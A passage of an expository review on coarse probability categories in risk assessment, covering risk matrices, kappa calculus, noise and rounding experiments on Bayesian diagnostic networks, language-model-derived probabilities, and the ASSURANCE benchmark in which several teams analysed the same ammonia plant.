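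Severity categories can also split one threat into parts that each seem unlikely. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) shows how this could distort a weather warning, using an example in which a probability below 10% counts as "unlikely" and triggers no warning. One forecast gives moderate, severe and extreme rain a 9% chance each, so it triggers no warning, even though the chance of at least moderate rain is 27%. Another forecast gives moderate rain an 11% chance and rules out anything worse, and it triggers a yellow warning.

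Taggart and Wilke instead use overlapping categories: "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme". The forecaster chooses a likelihood for each, and the highest resulting warning level applies. The first forecast then triggers at least a yellow warning. This amounts to reading several points from Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve, which gives the chance of losing at least a certain amount. Taggart and Wilke keep the left column and bottom row at the lowest level, as Cox's theorem requires, but for the practical reason that the service would otherwise issue warnings all the time.

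They also provide a way to score completed matrices against the weather that follows. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. Few users of matrices have a comparable check. Thomas and colleagues found no published study showing that matrices improve risk-management decisions. Mathematical proofs that errors are possible also can't show how often real decisions go wrong. Measuring that would require records of the ratings, what people did about them and what happened afterwards.

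### From a cell to a decision

Practitioners often defend matrices for reasons largely unrelated to exact ranking. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, argues that they keep workshops focused, help people set priorities consistently and prompt discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. Vatanpour and colleagues would also keep matrices to inform decisions but not to make them. Even Thomas and colleagues, who want the oil industry to stop using matrices, concede that using one may be better than doing nothing because any discussion of the risks helps. A matrix can therefore be a reasonable way to record a first assessment and choose what to examine next.

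Cox's objection to using the ratings to allocate money is harder to answer, because a colour does not show what a remedy costs or how much risk it removes. Suppose a red risk has an expected loss of $50,000 and costs $45,000 to eliminate, while a yellow one has an expected loss of $10,000 and costs $500. The net gain is $5,000 from fixing the red risk and $9,500 from fixing the yellow one. A manager with $45,000 who worked down the list by colour would spend it all on the red risk and have nothing left for the yellow one, which offers the larger gain.

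If the cell has numerical limits, the manager can compare them with the cost of a complete remedy. For the cell with expected losses between $10,000 and $250,000, the manager needs a better estimate or a caution rule only if the remedy costs between those two figures.

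## Simulations of diagnostic systems with coarse probabilities

Few organisations keep records that show how often a coarse rating leads to a bad decision, so it is easier to study the question with a computer experiment. Researchers take a diagnostic program with exact probabilities, make the probabilities coarser, and count how many diagnoses get worse.

Most of these programs use a *Bayesian network*, a diagram whose nodes are uncertain facts and whose arrows show which facts directly affect which others. In a network for a car that won't start, an arrow might run from "flat battery" to "lights fail". Each node has a table of probabilities. The table for "lights fail" might list a probability of 0.9 if the battery is flat and 0.02 if it isn't. When the user enters an observation, the software uses Bayes' rule to update the other probabilities. If 1% of cars have a flat battery, failed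 lights raise the probability of a flat battery to 0.009/(0.009 + 0.0198), or 31%.

A large network needs thousands of probabilities, and experts often have to guess them. So in the 1990s researchers developed networks that need much less precise information.

### Keeping only the sign

A *qualitative probabilistic network* replaces each probability table with signs. A plus means that one fact makes another more likely, and a minus means less likely. Signs multiply along a path, so two minuses in a row make a plus. Where two paths meet, two pluses give a plus, but a plus and a minus give a question mark, meaning that the combined effect is unknown.

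*Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* illustrates this ambiguity with the decision whether to have a flu shot. Suppose the shot cuts the chance of a flu fever from 10% to 4% but itself causes a fever in 1% of people (these figures are invented). The figures show that the shot makes a fever less likely overall, whereas the signs of the two effects show only that one lowers the chance of a fever and the other raises it.

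This is a serious limitation, because real evidence often conflicts. Henrion, Provan and colleagues (1994), in *An Experimental Comparison of Numerical and Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning*, call the results vacuous whenever evidence conflicts. Renooij and van der Gaag, in *Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution*, distinguish strong from weak influences and let a strong one outweigh a conflicting weak one. This resolves some conflicts, but not those between two strong influences. *Pivotal Pruning of Trade-offs in QPNs* points out that the conflict must lie on the paths between the observation and the fact of interest. An analyst who gets a question mark can therefore look for numbers on those paths and leave the rest of the network as signs.

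### Keeping only the order of magnitude

The *kappa calculus* keeps more information. It replaces each probability p with a whole number κ, which says how many times the probability has shrunk by a fixed factor ε. Darwiche and Goldszmidt (1994), in *On the Relation between Kappa Calculus and Probabilistic Reasoning*, use the rule

ε^(κ+1) < p ≤ ε^κ.

With a base of ε = 0.1, each step is a factor of ten.

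| Probability | κ |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 1 |
| 0.004 | 2 |
| 0.0003 | 3 |
| 0 | Infinity |

A probability of exactly 0.1 gets a κ of 1 under this rule but 0 under Henrion and colleagues' rule, so two programs can assign different κ values to a probability on a boundary.

The program finds the κ of "A and B" by adding the κ of A to the κ of B given A. For "A or B", it takes the smaller of the two κ values. To update A on evidence, it subtracts the κ of the evidence from the κ of A and the evidence together. Suppose a car has a bad fuel pump with probability 0.004 or a bad starter with probability 0.0003, either fault stops the engine with probability 0.9, and nothing else does. The two ways for the engine to fail have κ values of 2 and 3, so engine failure has a κ of 2. Once the engine has failed, the pump fault has a κ of 2 − 2 = 0 and the starter fault has a κ of 3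 − 2 = 1. These values match the exact probabilities, which are 93% and 7%.

Taking the smaller κ can underestimate the combined risk when there are many small risks. Suppose a machine has 25 independent parts, each with a 0.005 chance of failing in a year. Each part has a κ of 2, so the calculus also gives "at least one part fails" a κ of 2, which means a probability of at most 0.01. The true probability is about 0.12. A user who would shut down the machine at a failure risk above 5% would wrongly keep it running.

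Long chains of events cause a different error. In an example from Darwiche and Goldszmidt, each event has a probability of 0.8 if the one before it happened and 0.2 if it didn't. If the first event happens, the probability falls from 0.8 for the next event to 0.54 after five links and 0.503 after ten. With a base of 0.2, the kappa calculus instead gives every later event the same strength of belief.

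The choice of base also affects the rankings. Darwiche and Goldszmidt compared exact and coarse rankings of six possible car faults for eight combinations of symptoms. With a base of 0.2, the rankings agreed in all eight, provided ties were broken the right way. With a base of 0.02, the top two faults swapped places in three. In all three, the fuel gauge read "empty", and an empty tank ranked first in the exact network but below the fuel pump in the coarse version. A base of 0.02 gives every probability from 0.05 to 0.95 the same κ of 0, so it loses a lot of information about ordinary uncertainties.

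### Finding the fault in a car

Henrion and colleagues ran a larger test with a similar network that had nine named faults, three catch-all causes, and ten things a mechanic could check. For each of the twelve causes, they started with the most likely result of every check and then removed the results one at a time, beginning with the most expensive check. This gave them 116 cases, and the engine didn't start in any of them.

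The coarse program treated every fault with the lowest κ as plausible and divided the probability equally among them. If three faults tied, each got 1/3 and all others got 0. The researchers scored each program by the average probability it gave to the true fault. With a base of 0.1, the coarse program scored about as well as the exact one however many check results were available. Both scored about 0.15 with one result and 0.47 with all ten.

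They then made the faults more common. The two programs performed almost identically when the average probability of a fault before any checks was about 0.03 or less, but the coarse program did much worse at averages of 0.09 and 0.21.

A likely reason is the base of 0.1. When the average fault probability was about 0.03, the most common fault had a probability of 0.091, so every fault still had a κ of at least 1. When the average was 0.09, the most common fault had a probability of 0.23 and a κ of 0, the same as an almost certain event. If so, the 0.03 limit for coarse probabilities would change with a different base or a different spread of fault probabilities.

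The cases were also fairly easy because each used the typical symptoms of its fault and the network had short chains and few loops. Henrion and colleagues suggested that the method might suit machines, whose parts rarely fail, and some areas of medicine where each disease has a probability below 1%.

### Noise in three liver-disease networks

A coarse probability may also be wrong, because an expert can pick the wrong category. Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (1996), in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, tested this by adding random errors to the probabilities in three networks for liver and bile diseases, with 42, 146 and 245 nodes. They added the errors in log-odds, so no probability could go below 0 or above 1. At the lowest of their three noise levels, an error of one standard deviation turns a probability of 0.8 into 0.98 or 0.29. At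 the highest level, the standard deviation was three times as large.

Even so, the average probability that the networks assigned to the correct answer fell only modestly. Errors in the links between diseases and symptoms were more harmful than errors in how common the diseases were.

The paper offers two explanations. The first is that a diagnosis usually rests on a lot of evidence, which pushes the final probability close to 0 or 1, where errors make little difference. Suppose a disease has a prior probability of 0.01 but the network uses 0.001, and the symptoms are 100,000 times as likely with the disease as without it. The final probability is 0.999 with the right prior and 0.990 with the wrong one, so the doctor would almost certainly make the same decision.

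This explanation doesn't carry over well to predicting floods or accidents. Predictions often have no later evidence to outweigh an inaccurate initial estimate, so a probability ten times too low gives an expected loss ten times too low. Henrion and colleagues warn that predictive uses may be more sensitive to errors than diagnosis.

Their other explanation is that random errors cancel out over many cases. They imagine patients who each have a 70% chance of a disease. System A always gives the disease a probability of 0.7. System B gives it a probability of 1 for a random half of the patients and 0.4 for the rest. A system's score is the average probability it gives to the truth, which for A is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. (The paper misprints this as 0.56.) B's probabilities also average 0.7, so B scores 0.58 too.

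But B is a worse system, with a Brier score of 0.30 compared with 0.21 for A (lower is better). Suppose a £50 treatment fully prevents a £100 loss from the disease, so that treatment is worthwhile above a probability of 0.5. A doctor who follows A treats everyone, at £50 per patient. A doctor who follows B treats only the patients with a stated probability of 1. The untreated patients lose £70 on average, so the overall cost is £60 per patient, 20% more than with A.

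The paper's measure even gives exaggerated probabilities a higher score than accurate ones. A system that assigned a probability of 1 for every patient would score 0.7, while one that gave accurate probabilities would score 0.58. Henrion and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has this kind of flaw, but argue that if imprecision doesn't harm the diagnosis, it shouldn't harm the decision. The two systems show that this doesn't follow when the quality of the diagnosis is measured as an average probability. Part of the robustness they found may therefore come from how they measured it.

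The test cases also favoured the original networks, because the researchers generated the cases from the full model that the three networks came from. This made the original probabilities correct by construction, although the model's builders had converted many of them from a five-point scale of how often a disease causes a symptom. The experiment shows how much extra errors harm a model that is already correct, but real users don't know whether their model is correct.

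### Rounding, and the danger of zero

In *Impact of Quality of Bayesian Network Parameters on Accuracy*, Onisko and Druzdzel (2011) rounded the probabilities in HEPAR II, a network that covers 11 liver diseases, to coarser and coarser scales. The network has 70 variables and 2,139 probabilities. At each level of rounding, they checked how often its top diagnosis was right for 699 real patients.

The network was right for 59.5% of patients when probabilities were rounded to hundredths, but for only 29.5% when they were rounded to tenths. Replacing every zero created by rounding with a tiny probability, such as 0.001, raised accuracy to 58.2%.

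| Values allowed | Share of probabilities that became 0 | Accuracy with zeros | Accuracy with tiny values instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundredths | 5% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| Tenths | 19% | 29.5% | 58.2% |
| Fifths | 28% | 21.9% | 57.5% |
| 0, ½ and 1 | 49% | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| 0 and 1 | 68% | 16.1% | 47.9% |

A zero does so much harm because no other evidence can offset it. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each disease by the probability of each symptom in patients with that disease, so a single zero makes the whole product zero. Suppose a symptom occurs in 4% of patients with disease X and 20% of patients with disease Y, the two diseases are equally common, and the other evidence favours X by 1,000 to 1. The odds of X over Y are then 1,000 × 0.04/0.20, or 200 to 1. Rounding to tenths turns 4% into 0 and reduces the odds of X to zero. Replacing that zero with 0.001 gives odds of 5 to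 1, which are far too low but still favour X.

Onisko and Druzdzel got similar results whether they set the tiny value to 0.0001, 0.001 or 0.01. They describe the remaining effect of rounding as minimal, which is fair for rounding to tenths but too generous for the coarsest scale. A network limited to "almost certain" and "almost impossible" misdiagnosed about 80 more of the 699 patients than the one rounded to hundredths. Onisko and Druzdzel found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment on models for inflammation of the urinary system, heart scans and fetal heart monitoring.

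People can easily make the same error with words. If someone reads "negligible" as zero and reasons consistently, no new evidence can change their mind. They will also miss small risks that add up. If each of 1,000 independent sites has a "negligible" 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident is about 9.5%. Anyone who defines "negligible" should therefore give it an upper limit, and any program that uses the word should store it as a small positive number.

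In an older experiment, the early medical expert system MYCIN was even more tolerant of coarse inputs. MYCIN used a scale with 1,000 steps to express how strongly evidence supported a conclusion. Onisko and Druzdzel report that Clancey and Cooper reduced the scale to 100, 10, 5, 3 and 2 steps, and that the program's performance changed noticeably only with 3 or 2. But MYCIN's numbers were not probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show that a Bayesian network can safely use five categories.

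### Overconfident and underconfident numbers

In *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters* (2024), Onisko and Druzdzel repeated the noise experiment on HEPAR II. They found that the average probability of the true disease rose as the noise grew, probably because the noise made every disease look more common. But the order of the most likely diseases changed for individual patients, which would matter to a doctor and didn't show up in the average.

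They then counted correct diagnoses in HEPAR II and seven other medical models. Accuracy fell as noise increased, but the loss was minimal when the noise had a standard deviation below about 0.2 on the log-odds scale. An error of that size multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.6.

This gives a rough way to judge a scale. If a small probability is equally likely to be anywhere in a tenfold band on a logarithmic scale, replacing it with the middle of the band gives an error with a standard deviation of about 0.29, somewhat above the safe region. A scale with twofold steps gives about 0.09, well inside the safe region. Both figures assume that the expert has picked the right band. Being off by a whole tenfold band is an error of 1.

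The study also tested biased errors. Overconfident errors, which push probabilities towards 0 and 1, did the least harm. Random errors did more, and underconfident errors, which pull probabilities closer together, did the most. At the same noise level, however, the method changes probabilities more in the underconfident version, so the result doesn't mean that experts should exaggerate. For example, if a symptom is present with probability 0.9 and absent with probability 0.1, an error of one unit changes these to 0.989 and 0.011 in the overconfident version, but to 0.474 and 0.526 in the underconfident one, which reverses their order.

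Counting correct diagnoses also makes overconfidence look safer than it is. Lowering a disease's final probability from 0.01 to 0.001 rarely changes which disease ranks first, but it makes the expected loss from ignoring that disease ten times too small. The companion paper *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Errors in Their Structure* (2024) gives an extreme example of a failure that accuracy can hide. If a cancer affects one person in a million, a program that never detects it is right 99.9999% of the time.

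The companion paper suggests that leaving out an important fact can matter more than describing it roughly. Its score measures how well a model separates patients with a condition from those without it, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Removing the most informative 20% of the nodes from the fetal heart model lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.83, and removing 40% lowered it to 0.64. An analyst with limited time may therefore do better to look for missing causes than to refine the numbers for known ones.

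Onisko and Druzdzel say they found no other researchers who had followed up their noise experiments. Their eight models provide better evidence than one would, but seven are small networks learned from public datasets. The study also treats the original probabilities as perfect, so it measures only how much accuracy a model loses when those probabilities change.

### Coarse inputs in current systems

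Some systems in use still start from coarse judgements. In many countries, health workers find out why someone died by interviewing the family, a method known as *verbal autopsy*. *Calibration of answer probabilities in verbal autopsies by internal consistency* (Liley, Higgins and Cowan, 2025) explains that physicians use letters to grade how often each cause of death produces each symptom. The InterVA programs convert the letters to probabilities with a fixed table. Another program, InSilicoVA, estimates the conversion from data instead.

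*Probabilistic Methods for Verbal Autopsy Interpretation* describes an earlier InterVA scale with 13 steps, most of them about twice the one before. Judging by the noise results, steps of that size should do little harm. But the scale also includes "impossible", with a probability of exactly 0. InterVA multiplies the probabilities of all the symptoms the family reports, so one mistaken report of a symptom rated "impossible" for the true cause of death could rule that cause out.

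Giving "inevitable" a probability of 1 is less dangerous in InterVA because the program ignores symptoms that the family says were absent. A program that counted absent symptoms would rule out a cause whenever one of its "inevitable" symptoms was reported absent, because that absence would have a probability of 0 given the cause.

These numbers are difficult to check. The World Health Organization changed the standard questionnaire considerably in 2022, and Liley and colleagues report that the updated algorithm has not been validated because physicians have not assigned a cause of death to any interviews on the new form.

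Newer systems get coarse judgements from language models. *MoBayes* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) uses one to interview simulated patients. When a patient says "I think I had a fever", the language model records the fever and can choose one of five labels, from "very likely" to "very unlikely". A separate program converts the label to a weight and uses it to update the probability of each disease. *MoBayes* uses labels because language models are better at ranking things than at giving accurate probabilities. An answer with a low weight has little effect, so a hesitant reply can't rule out a disease by itself.

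On one set of 100 simulated patients, MoBayes ranked the right disease first for 82, compared with 60 for the best rival method. Only the patients' answers were coarse. The probabilities linking diseases to symptoms came from about a million training records, so the result doesn't show that five labels are enough.

*IDEA* (2026) reports a more direct test. Its system also converts a language model's probability words to numbers, and the test randomly replaced some of the words in the training data with neighbouring ones, such as "somewhat likely" for "likely". On five sets of decisions, changing 10% of the words reduced accuracy only slightly, by 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points, but changing 30% reduced it by 5.5 to 7.9 points.

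Language models can also supply the probabilities for a whole Bayesian network. Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) tested this on 80 published networks in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*. The models' estimates were closer to the published probabilities than random or uniform ones, and combining them with data improved them further. The method combines the two by treating each estimate as a number of past observations. Suppose a model estimates that a symptom occurs in 20% of cases, and the analyst gives this the weight of 10 observations. If the symptom then appears in none of 20 real cases, the combined estimate is (10 × 0.2 + 0)/(10 + 20), or 6.7%. The data alone would give an estimate of zero, which is dangerous because it treats the symptom as impossible.

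Saley, Gurnani and colleagues (2026) went further in *ProbMedTOD* by having a language model choose the symptoms, draw the network's arrows and estimate the probabilities. On 882 synthetic patients with 49 possible conditions, the resulting network ranked the correct condition first for 38% of patients and in the top five for 73%. Random ranking would have given 2% and 10%.

The network's probabilities were much worse than its rankings. The Brier score for its top diagnosis was 0.39, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always saying 0.5. A simple correction that makes every answer less confident reduced the score to 0.22. With only two possible diseases, this correction would turn 99% into about 72%. But giving every top diagnosis a 38% chance of being right would have scored about 0.24, so even the corrected probabilities added little. One likely cause of the overconfidence is that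 the network treats symptoms of the same disease as independent, which can count the same evidence more than once.

Saley and colleagues also replaced parts of the network with better versions built from a million cases. They scored each version from 0 to 1 by how high it ranked the correct diagnosis. For one small language model working with the network, better connections raised the score from 0.54 to 0.67, and better probabilities then raised it only to 0.70. These gains could depend on the order of the replacements, but they fit the finding that missing or wrong connections matter more than rough probabilities.

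### From the likeliest diagnosis to a decision

Most of these experiments concern only which diagnosis is most likely. If checks cost about the same, that is enough for a mechanic who will check the faults one by one, but often not for a doctor, because an unlikely disease can be the one most worth testing for.

Suppose a patient has a 96% chance of a harmless illness and a 4% chance of a dangerous one. A test costs £300, and missing the dangerous illness costs £20,000. Testing is worthwhile if the probability of the dangerous illness is above 1.5%, so the doctor should test. With a base of 0.1, the kappa calculus gives the harmless illness a κ of 0 and the dangerous one a κ of 1. The car experiment's scoring method would count this as a perfect diagnosis if the illness turned out to be harmless. It would also give the dangerous illness a probability of 0, and a doctor who used that probability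 would skip the test.

Reading the κ of 1 as a range is safer. The probability is then between 0.01 and 0.1 and the expected loss between £200 and £2,000, so the doctor can see that κ alone isn't enough to decide whether the £300 test is worth ordering. *An Order of Magnitude Calculus* extends the kappa approach to gains and losses as well as probabilities, but a method that keeps only orders of magnitude can't reliably distinguish a test cost of £300 from an expected loss of £800. The doctor needs to know whether the probability is above 0.015, or needs a rule for what to do when that is unknown.

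## Repeated analyses of the same hazard

The simulations measured how much harm a rough number does when the true risk is known. Nobody knows the true risk of a rare accident at a chemical plant, but several teams can analyse the same plant separately and compare their answers. If competent teams disagree by a factor of 100, any one team's figure looks more precise than it is.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre organised an early comparison of this kind, on an ammonia storage facility. Its *1987 Programme Progress Report Industrial Hazards* (1988) lists 13 teams from ten countries, of which 11 took part. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000), in *ASSURANCE*, report that the results differed very widely but that the causes could not be traced in enough detail. A second project, also called ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001 and set out to find those causes.

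### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes a project in which seven teams analysed the risks of the same ammonia store. The store was a real plant with a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and places to unload ships and trucks. The organisers invented its surroundings to keep it anonymous. The teams came from consultancies, research institutes, a university and a safety regulator. They received the same documents, visited the site together and saw the answers to one another's questions.

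Six teams estimated how often each of 11 accidents would happen. The highest estimate was at least 12 times the lowest for every accident, and about 25,000 times the lowest for one. The teams then agreed on inputs such as pipe lengths and the number of deliveries, and recalculated. The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest for seven of the accidents.

| Accident | First estimates | After agreeing on inputs |
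|---|---|---|
| Truck unloading arm breaks | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| 10-inch discharge pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch distribution pipe breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship unloading arm breaks | 1,400 | 620 |
| Ship's tank ruptures | 250 | 250 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |
| 8-inch feed pipe leaks badly | 42 | 26 |

Much of the disagreement about pipes came from different assumptions about their length and hours of use, rather than about how often pipes fail. For the feed pipe, two teams used almost the same failure rate, about 1 in 10 million per metre per year. One applied it to 50 metres of pipe and the other to 966 metres, so their estimates were 5 and 95 in a million per year. For the discharge pipe, one team assumed 20 hours of use a year, while others assumed constant use, which is more than 400 times as long.

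Lauridsen and colleagues attribute some of this to the exercise, in which the accident descriptions were ambiguous and the teams had little contact with plant staff. The first estimates therefore probably exaggerate how much the teams would disagree on an ordinary job. But real reports can also contain a wrong pipe length, and a reader who sees only the final frequency can't spot it.

For the truck unloading arm, one team split the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. The team found failure data only for the first and had to guess the frequencies of the other three, which made up most of its total. Its revised estimate was 2.1 in 1,000 a year, 350 times the next highest estimate. It could still be right, because drivers do pull away with hoses attached, and leaving out a cause for lack of data amounts to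 giving it a frequency of zero.

Lauridsen and colleagues say that agreeing on inputs reduced the range to one or two orders of magnitude, except for the truck arm, but in their own figures four of the 11 accidents still had ranges wider than a factor of 100. The range for the truck's tank widened because one team's estimate rose more than 600-fold. Only the discharge pipe had all its estimates within a factor of ten, so an order-of-magnitude band would usually have been too narrow to include every team's estimate.

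### From frequencies to safety zones

The teams also disagreed about what would happen in each accident. The term "catastrophic rupture" was ambiguous, even though the analyses gave numerical results. Some teams took it to mean that all the ammonia in the refrigerated tank escapes into the air at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one assumed that 40% of the roof would fail. The teams' estimates of how much of the ammonia spilled from a ruptured ship's tank would evaporate ranged from 8% to 60%.

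Planners use such results to decide where people may live. A *risk contour* joins the places where someone who was always there would have the same yearly chance of being killed by an accident at the plant. Among the five teams whose contours could be compared, the average distance from the plant to the contour for a chance of 1 in 100,000 ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres. For 1 in a million, the limit that Dutch planners used for new plants, it ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres.

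If the contours were circles, a planner applying the Dutch limit would prohibit houses 700 metres from the hazard and allow them at 1,800 metres, whichever team did the analysis. At 1,000 metres, three teams would put a site inside the contour and two outside. The disagreement therefore affects only a ring of land about 850 metres wide.

The teams also calculated the chance of accidents that kill many people. At a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, their estimates of the number of people affected ranged from 20 to 2,000. The Dutch limit was 10, so all the teams agreed that the plant was unacceptable despite the hundredfold range. Agreement was easier because the organisers had placed an unrealistically large population near the plant.

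### Whether rankings are steadier

Lauridsen and colleagues report good agreement on which accidents were most and least likely. *Kendall's W* measures this kind of agreement on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). For m teams ranking n accidents without ties,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

Each accident has a total, the sum of the ranks it received, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Six teams estimated eight of the accidents in both rounds. Their first estimates give S = 1,028 and W = 0.68, which is fairly strong agreement for estimates that differ by factors of thousands.

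After the teams agreed on inputs, W fell to 0.59 (corrected for ties). Many of the estimates had moved close together, so small differences now determined their order. But all six teams now ranked the accident involving the ship unloading arm as the most frequent. Someone deciding what to inspect first could use that ranking without trusting any of the estimated frequencies.

The seventh team ranked the accidents without numerical frequencies, by counting the independent failures each one required. It put the ship unloading arm among the least likely accidents, because four things had to go wrong, and the truck's tank among the most likely. In the first round, the other six teams had all ranked the truck's tank last of the eight. Counting failures ignores how likely each one is. An accident that needs two independent failures, each with a chance of 1 in 100, has a chance of 1 in 10,000, so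 it is much more likely than an accident that needs one failure with a yearly chance of 1 in a million.

A later exercise gives less support to the idea that rankings are steady. In *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment*, Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini (2007) asked government safety specialists from several countries to review an existing analysis of a plant that handled sulphur dioxide and ethanol. The specialists' changes led to considerably different totals, and they disagreed about which accidents contributed most. Reviewing a finished analysis did not produce noticeably closer agreement than starting from scratch. The consultant who supplied the original frequencies complained that some reviewers' figures were unrealistic and probably had no support in any data source.

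### Whether raters choose the same category

Such disagreements also arise when analysts sort hazards into categories. The ASSURANCE teams had different ideas of what counted as a "likely" or "catastrophic" event, and several changed their category definitions from project to project.

The percentage of cases on which two raters agree can be misleading, because they will sometimes agree by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

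κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two inspectors each rate 80 of the same 100 hazards "low" and 20 "high", and they agree on 74. If they had assigned the same numbers of labels at random, they would have agreed on about 68, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.74 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.19, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

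The ASSURANCE frequencies allow a rough test of agreement on categories. If each team had reported only a tenfold band for each of the eight accidents, such as "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year", pairs of teams would have chosen the same band 27% of the time in the first round, against 19% expected by chance. Fleiss's kappa, which handles more than two raters, is 0.10. However, it counts neighbouring bands as disagreement, and 74% of the pairs would have been in the same band or neighbouring ones.

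In the second round, kappa falls to zero, although 79% of pairs are now in the same or neighbouring bands. Many of the revised estimates are close to 1 in a million, the boundary between two bands, so teams that said 0.9 and 1.0 in a million count as disagreeing. Putting estimates exactly on a boundary into the lower band would raise kappa to 0.08. A low kappa can therefore come from badly placed boundaries as well as from real disagreement. Asking the teams directly for a category might also have given different results.

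Miller (2018), an independent safety consultant, argues in *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong* that risk matrices have very little repeatability. A user may have to guess whether "likelihood" refers to one operation, a year or the life of the plant, and whether "severity" means the worst outcome or the most probable one. This ambiguity is a good reason to expect users to disagree, but Miller doesn't measure how much they do.

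Two raters can also choose the same category when their estimates differ widely. In the matrix for the sulphur dioxide plant, the lowest likelihood category covers accidents that nobody expects during the plant's life. An accident with a yearly chance of 1 in a million has a 0.004% chance of happening over 40 years, and one with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 has a 0.4% chance. Two raters with these estimates would probably both choose the lowest category and never discover that they differed by a factor of 100.

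### Agreement by common rules

Teams agree more closely when they follow the same instructions. *Benchmark risk analysis models* (2002), from the Dutch public-health institute RIVM, compared five sets of tools on an imaginary Dutch plant. RIVM asked the participants to use the national guidelines, and their results were largely within a factor of ten of each other. Every participant still departed from the guidelines somewhere, and the differences were larger where the guidelines were less detailed. According to RIVM, the Netherlands now prescribes both the software and the manual.

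This standardisation makes decisions more consistent, since two similar plants should get similar results whichever consultant they hire. Abrahamsson (2002), in *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, suggests that fixed numerical limits on risk may need this degree of standardisation to make sense, but worries that it could discourage better models and data. Standardisation also doesn't make the results more accurate. If the prescribed failure rate is ten times too low, every team will make the same mistake.

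The same warning applies to the closest agreement in ASSURANCE. In the second round, three teams gave exactly the same frequency for the feed pipe, 0.9 in a million per year. Because all three had multiplied a standard rate of about 1 in 10 million per metre by 10 metres and by the share of the year the pipe was in use, their results count as only one piece of evidence.

### What a hundredfold range leaves standing

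Suppose several teams' estimates of the yearly chance of a tank rupture range from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. If a rupture would cost £50 million, the expected loss is between £50 and £5,000 a year.

| Decision | Same answer from every team? |
|---|---|
| Pay £10,000 a year to prevent the rupture | Yes, it costs too much |
| Pay £20 a year to prevent it | Yes, it is worth buying |
| Pay £500 a year to prevent it | No, it is worth buying only above 1 in 100,000 |
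| Choose between equally priced measures that cut the chance by 50% and 90% | Yes, choose the 90% cut |
| Decide whether the tank meets a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year | No |

The choice between the two measures doesn't depend on the frequency, but the teams must roughly agree on how well each measure works. Teams whose estimates differ can also agree on how this tank ranks against another. If every team thinks the second tank is ten times as likely to rupture, they agree on which is more dangerous, even when the range of estimates for one tank overlaps the range for the other. The user therefore needs each team's estimates for both tanks, because the two overall ranges don't show whether the teams agree on the order.

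### Whether the numbers help

Miller thinks all predictions of this kind "distort understanding" and would replace them with reasoned arguments about which accidents are plausible and which safeguards work. In one example, companies built installations with welded joints because flanges raised the calculated risk. Flanges make it easier to isolate and inspect equipment, so Miller thinks removing them could make a plant less safe. Miller also describes leak frequencies quoted to four significant figures for types of leak that may have no recorded cases.

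Even one recorded case gives very little information about how often an event occurs. If one leak has occurred in 10,000 equipment-years, the best estimate is 1 in 10,000 a year, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Analysts can also understate their margins of error. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier exercise on system reliability in which each team's stated range was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates.

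However, Miller overstates one finding by saying that the ASSURANCE report attributes the differences that remained after the second round to "analysts guessing". In the report, that phrase refers only to the three causes of the truck-arm accident for which there was no data.

Defenders of the method often say that comparisons are more reliable than totals. Abrahamsson agrees when the alternatives are very similar, such as two routes for the same road, because most errors then affect both. Miller replies that errors in a comparison can be as large as errors in the totals. If two risks estimated at 5 and 4 could be as high as 50 and 40, with the same error in both, the difference could be anything from 1 to 10. This matters when deciding how much to spend on reducing the larger risk, but it doesn't change which risk is larger. If the errors are independent, the order can change too.

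Fabbri and colleagues defend the calculation for what people learn while doing it, and don't think the final number is necessarily the most important result. ASSURANCE supports this view. The teams could trace a 20,000-fold disagreement to a pipe's length and hours of use because each had written those figures down. If they had all called the accident "unlikely", they would have had no reason to look for the difference. This strongly supports recording the calculation, but does little to justify giving a decision-maker only the total.

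Similar comparisons continue for newer technologies. In *Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods*, nine partners analysed an imaginary hydrogen refuelling station. Saturnino, Pastor and Planas (2025) compared programs that model accidents in *Benchmark Analysis of Accident Modelling Software Applied to Hydrogen Storage*.

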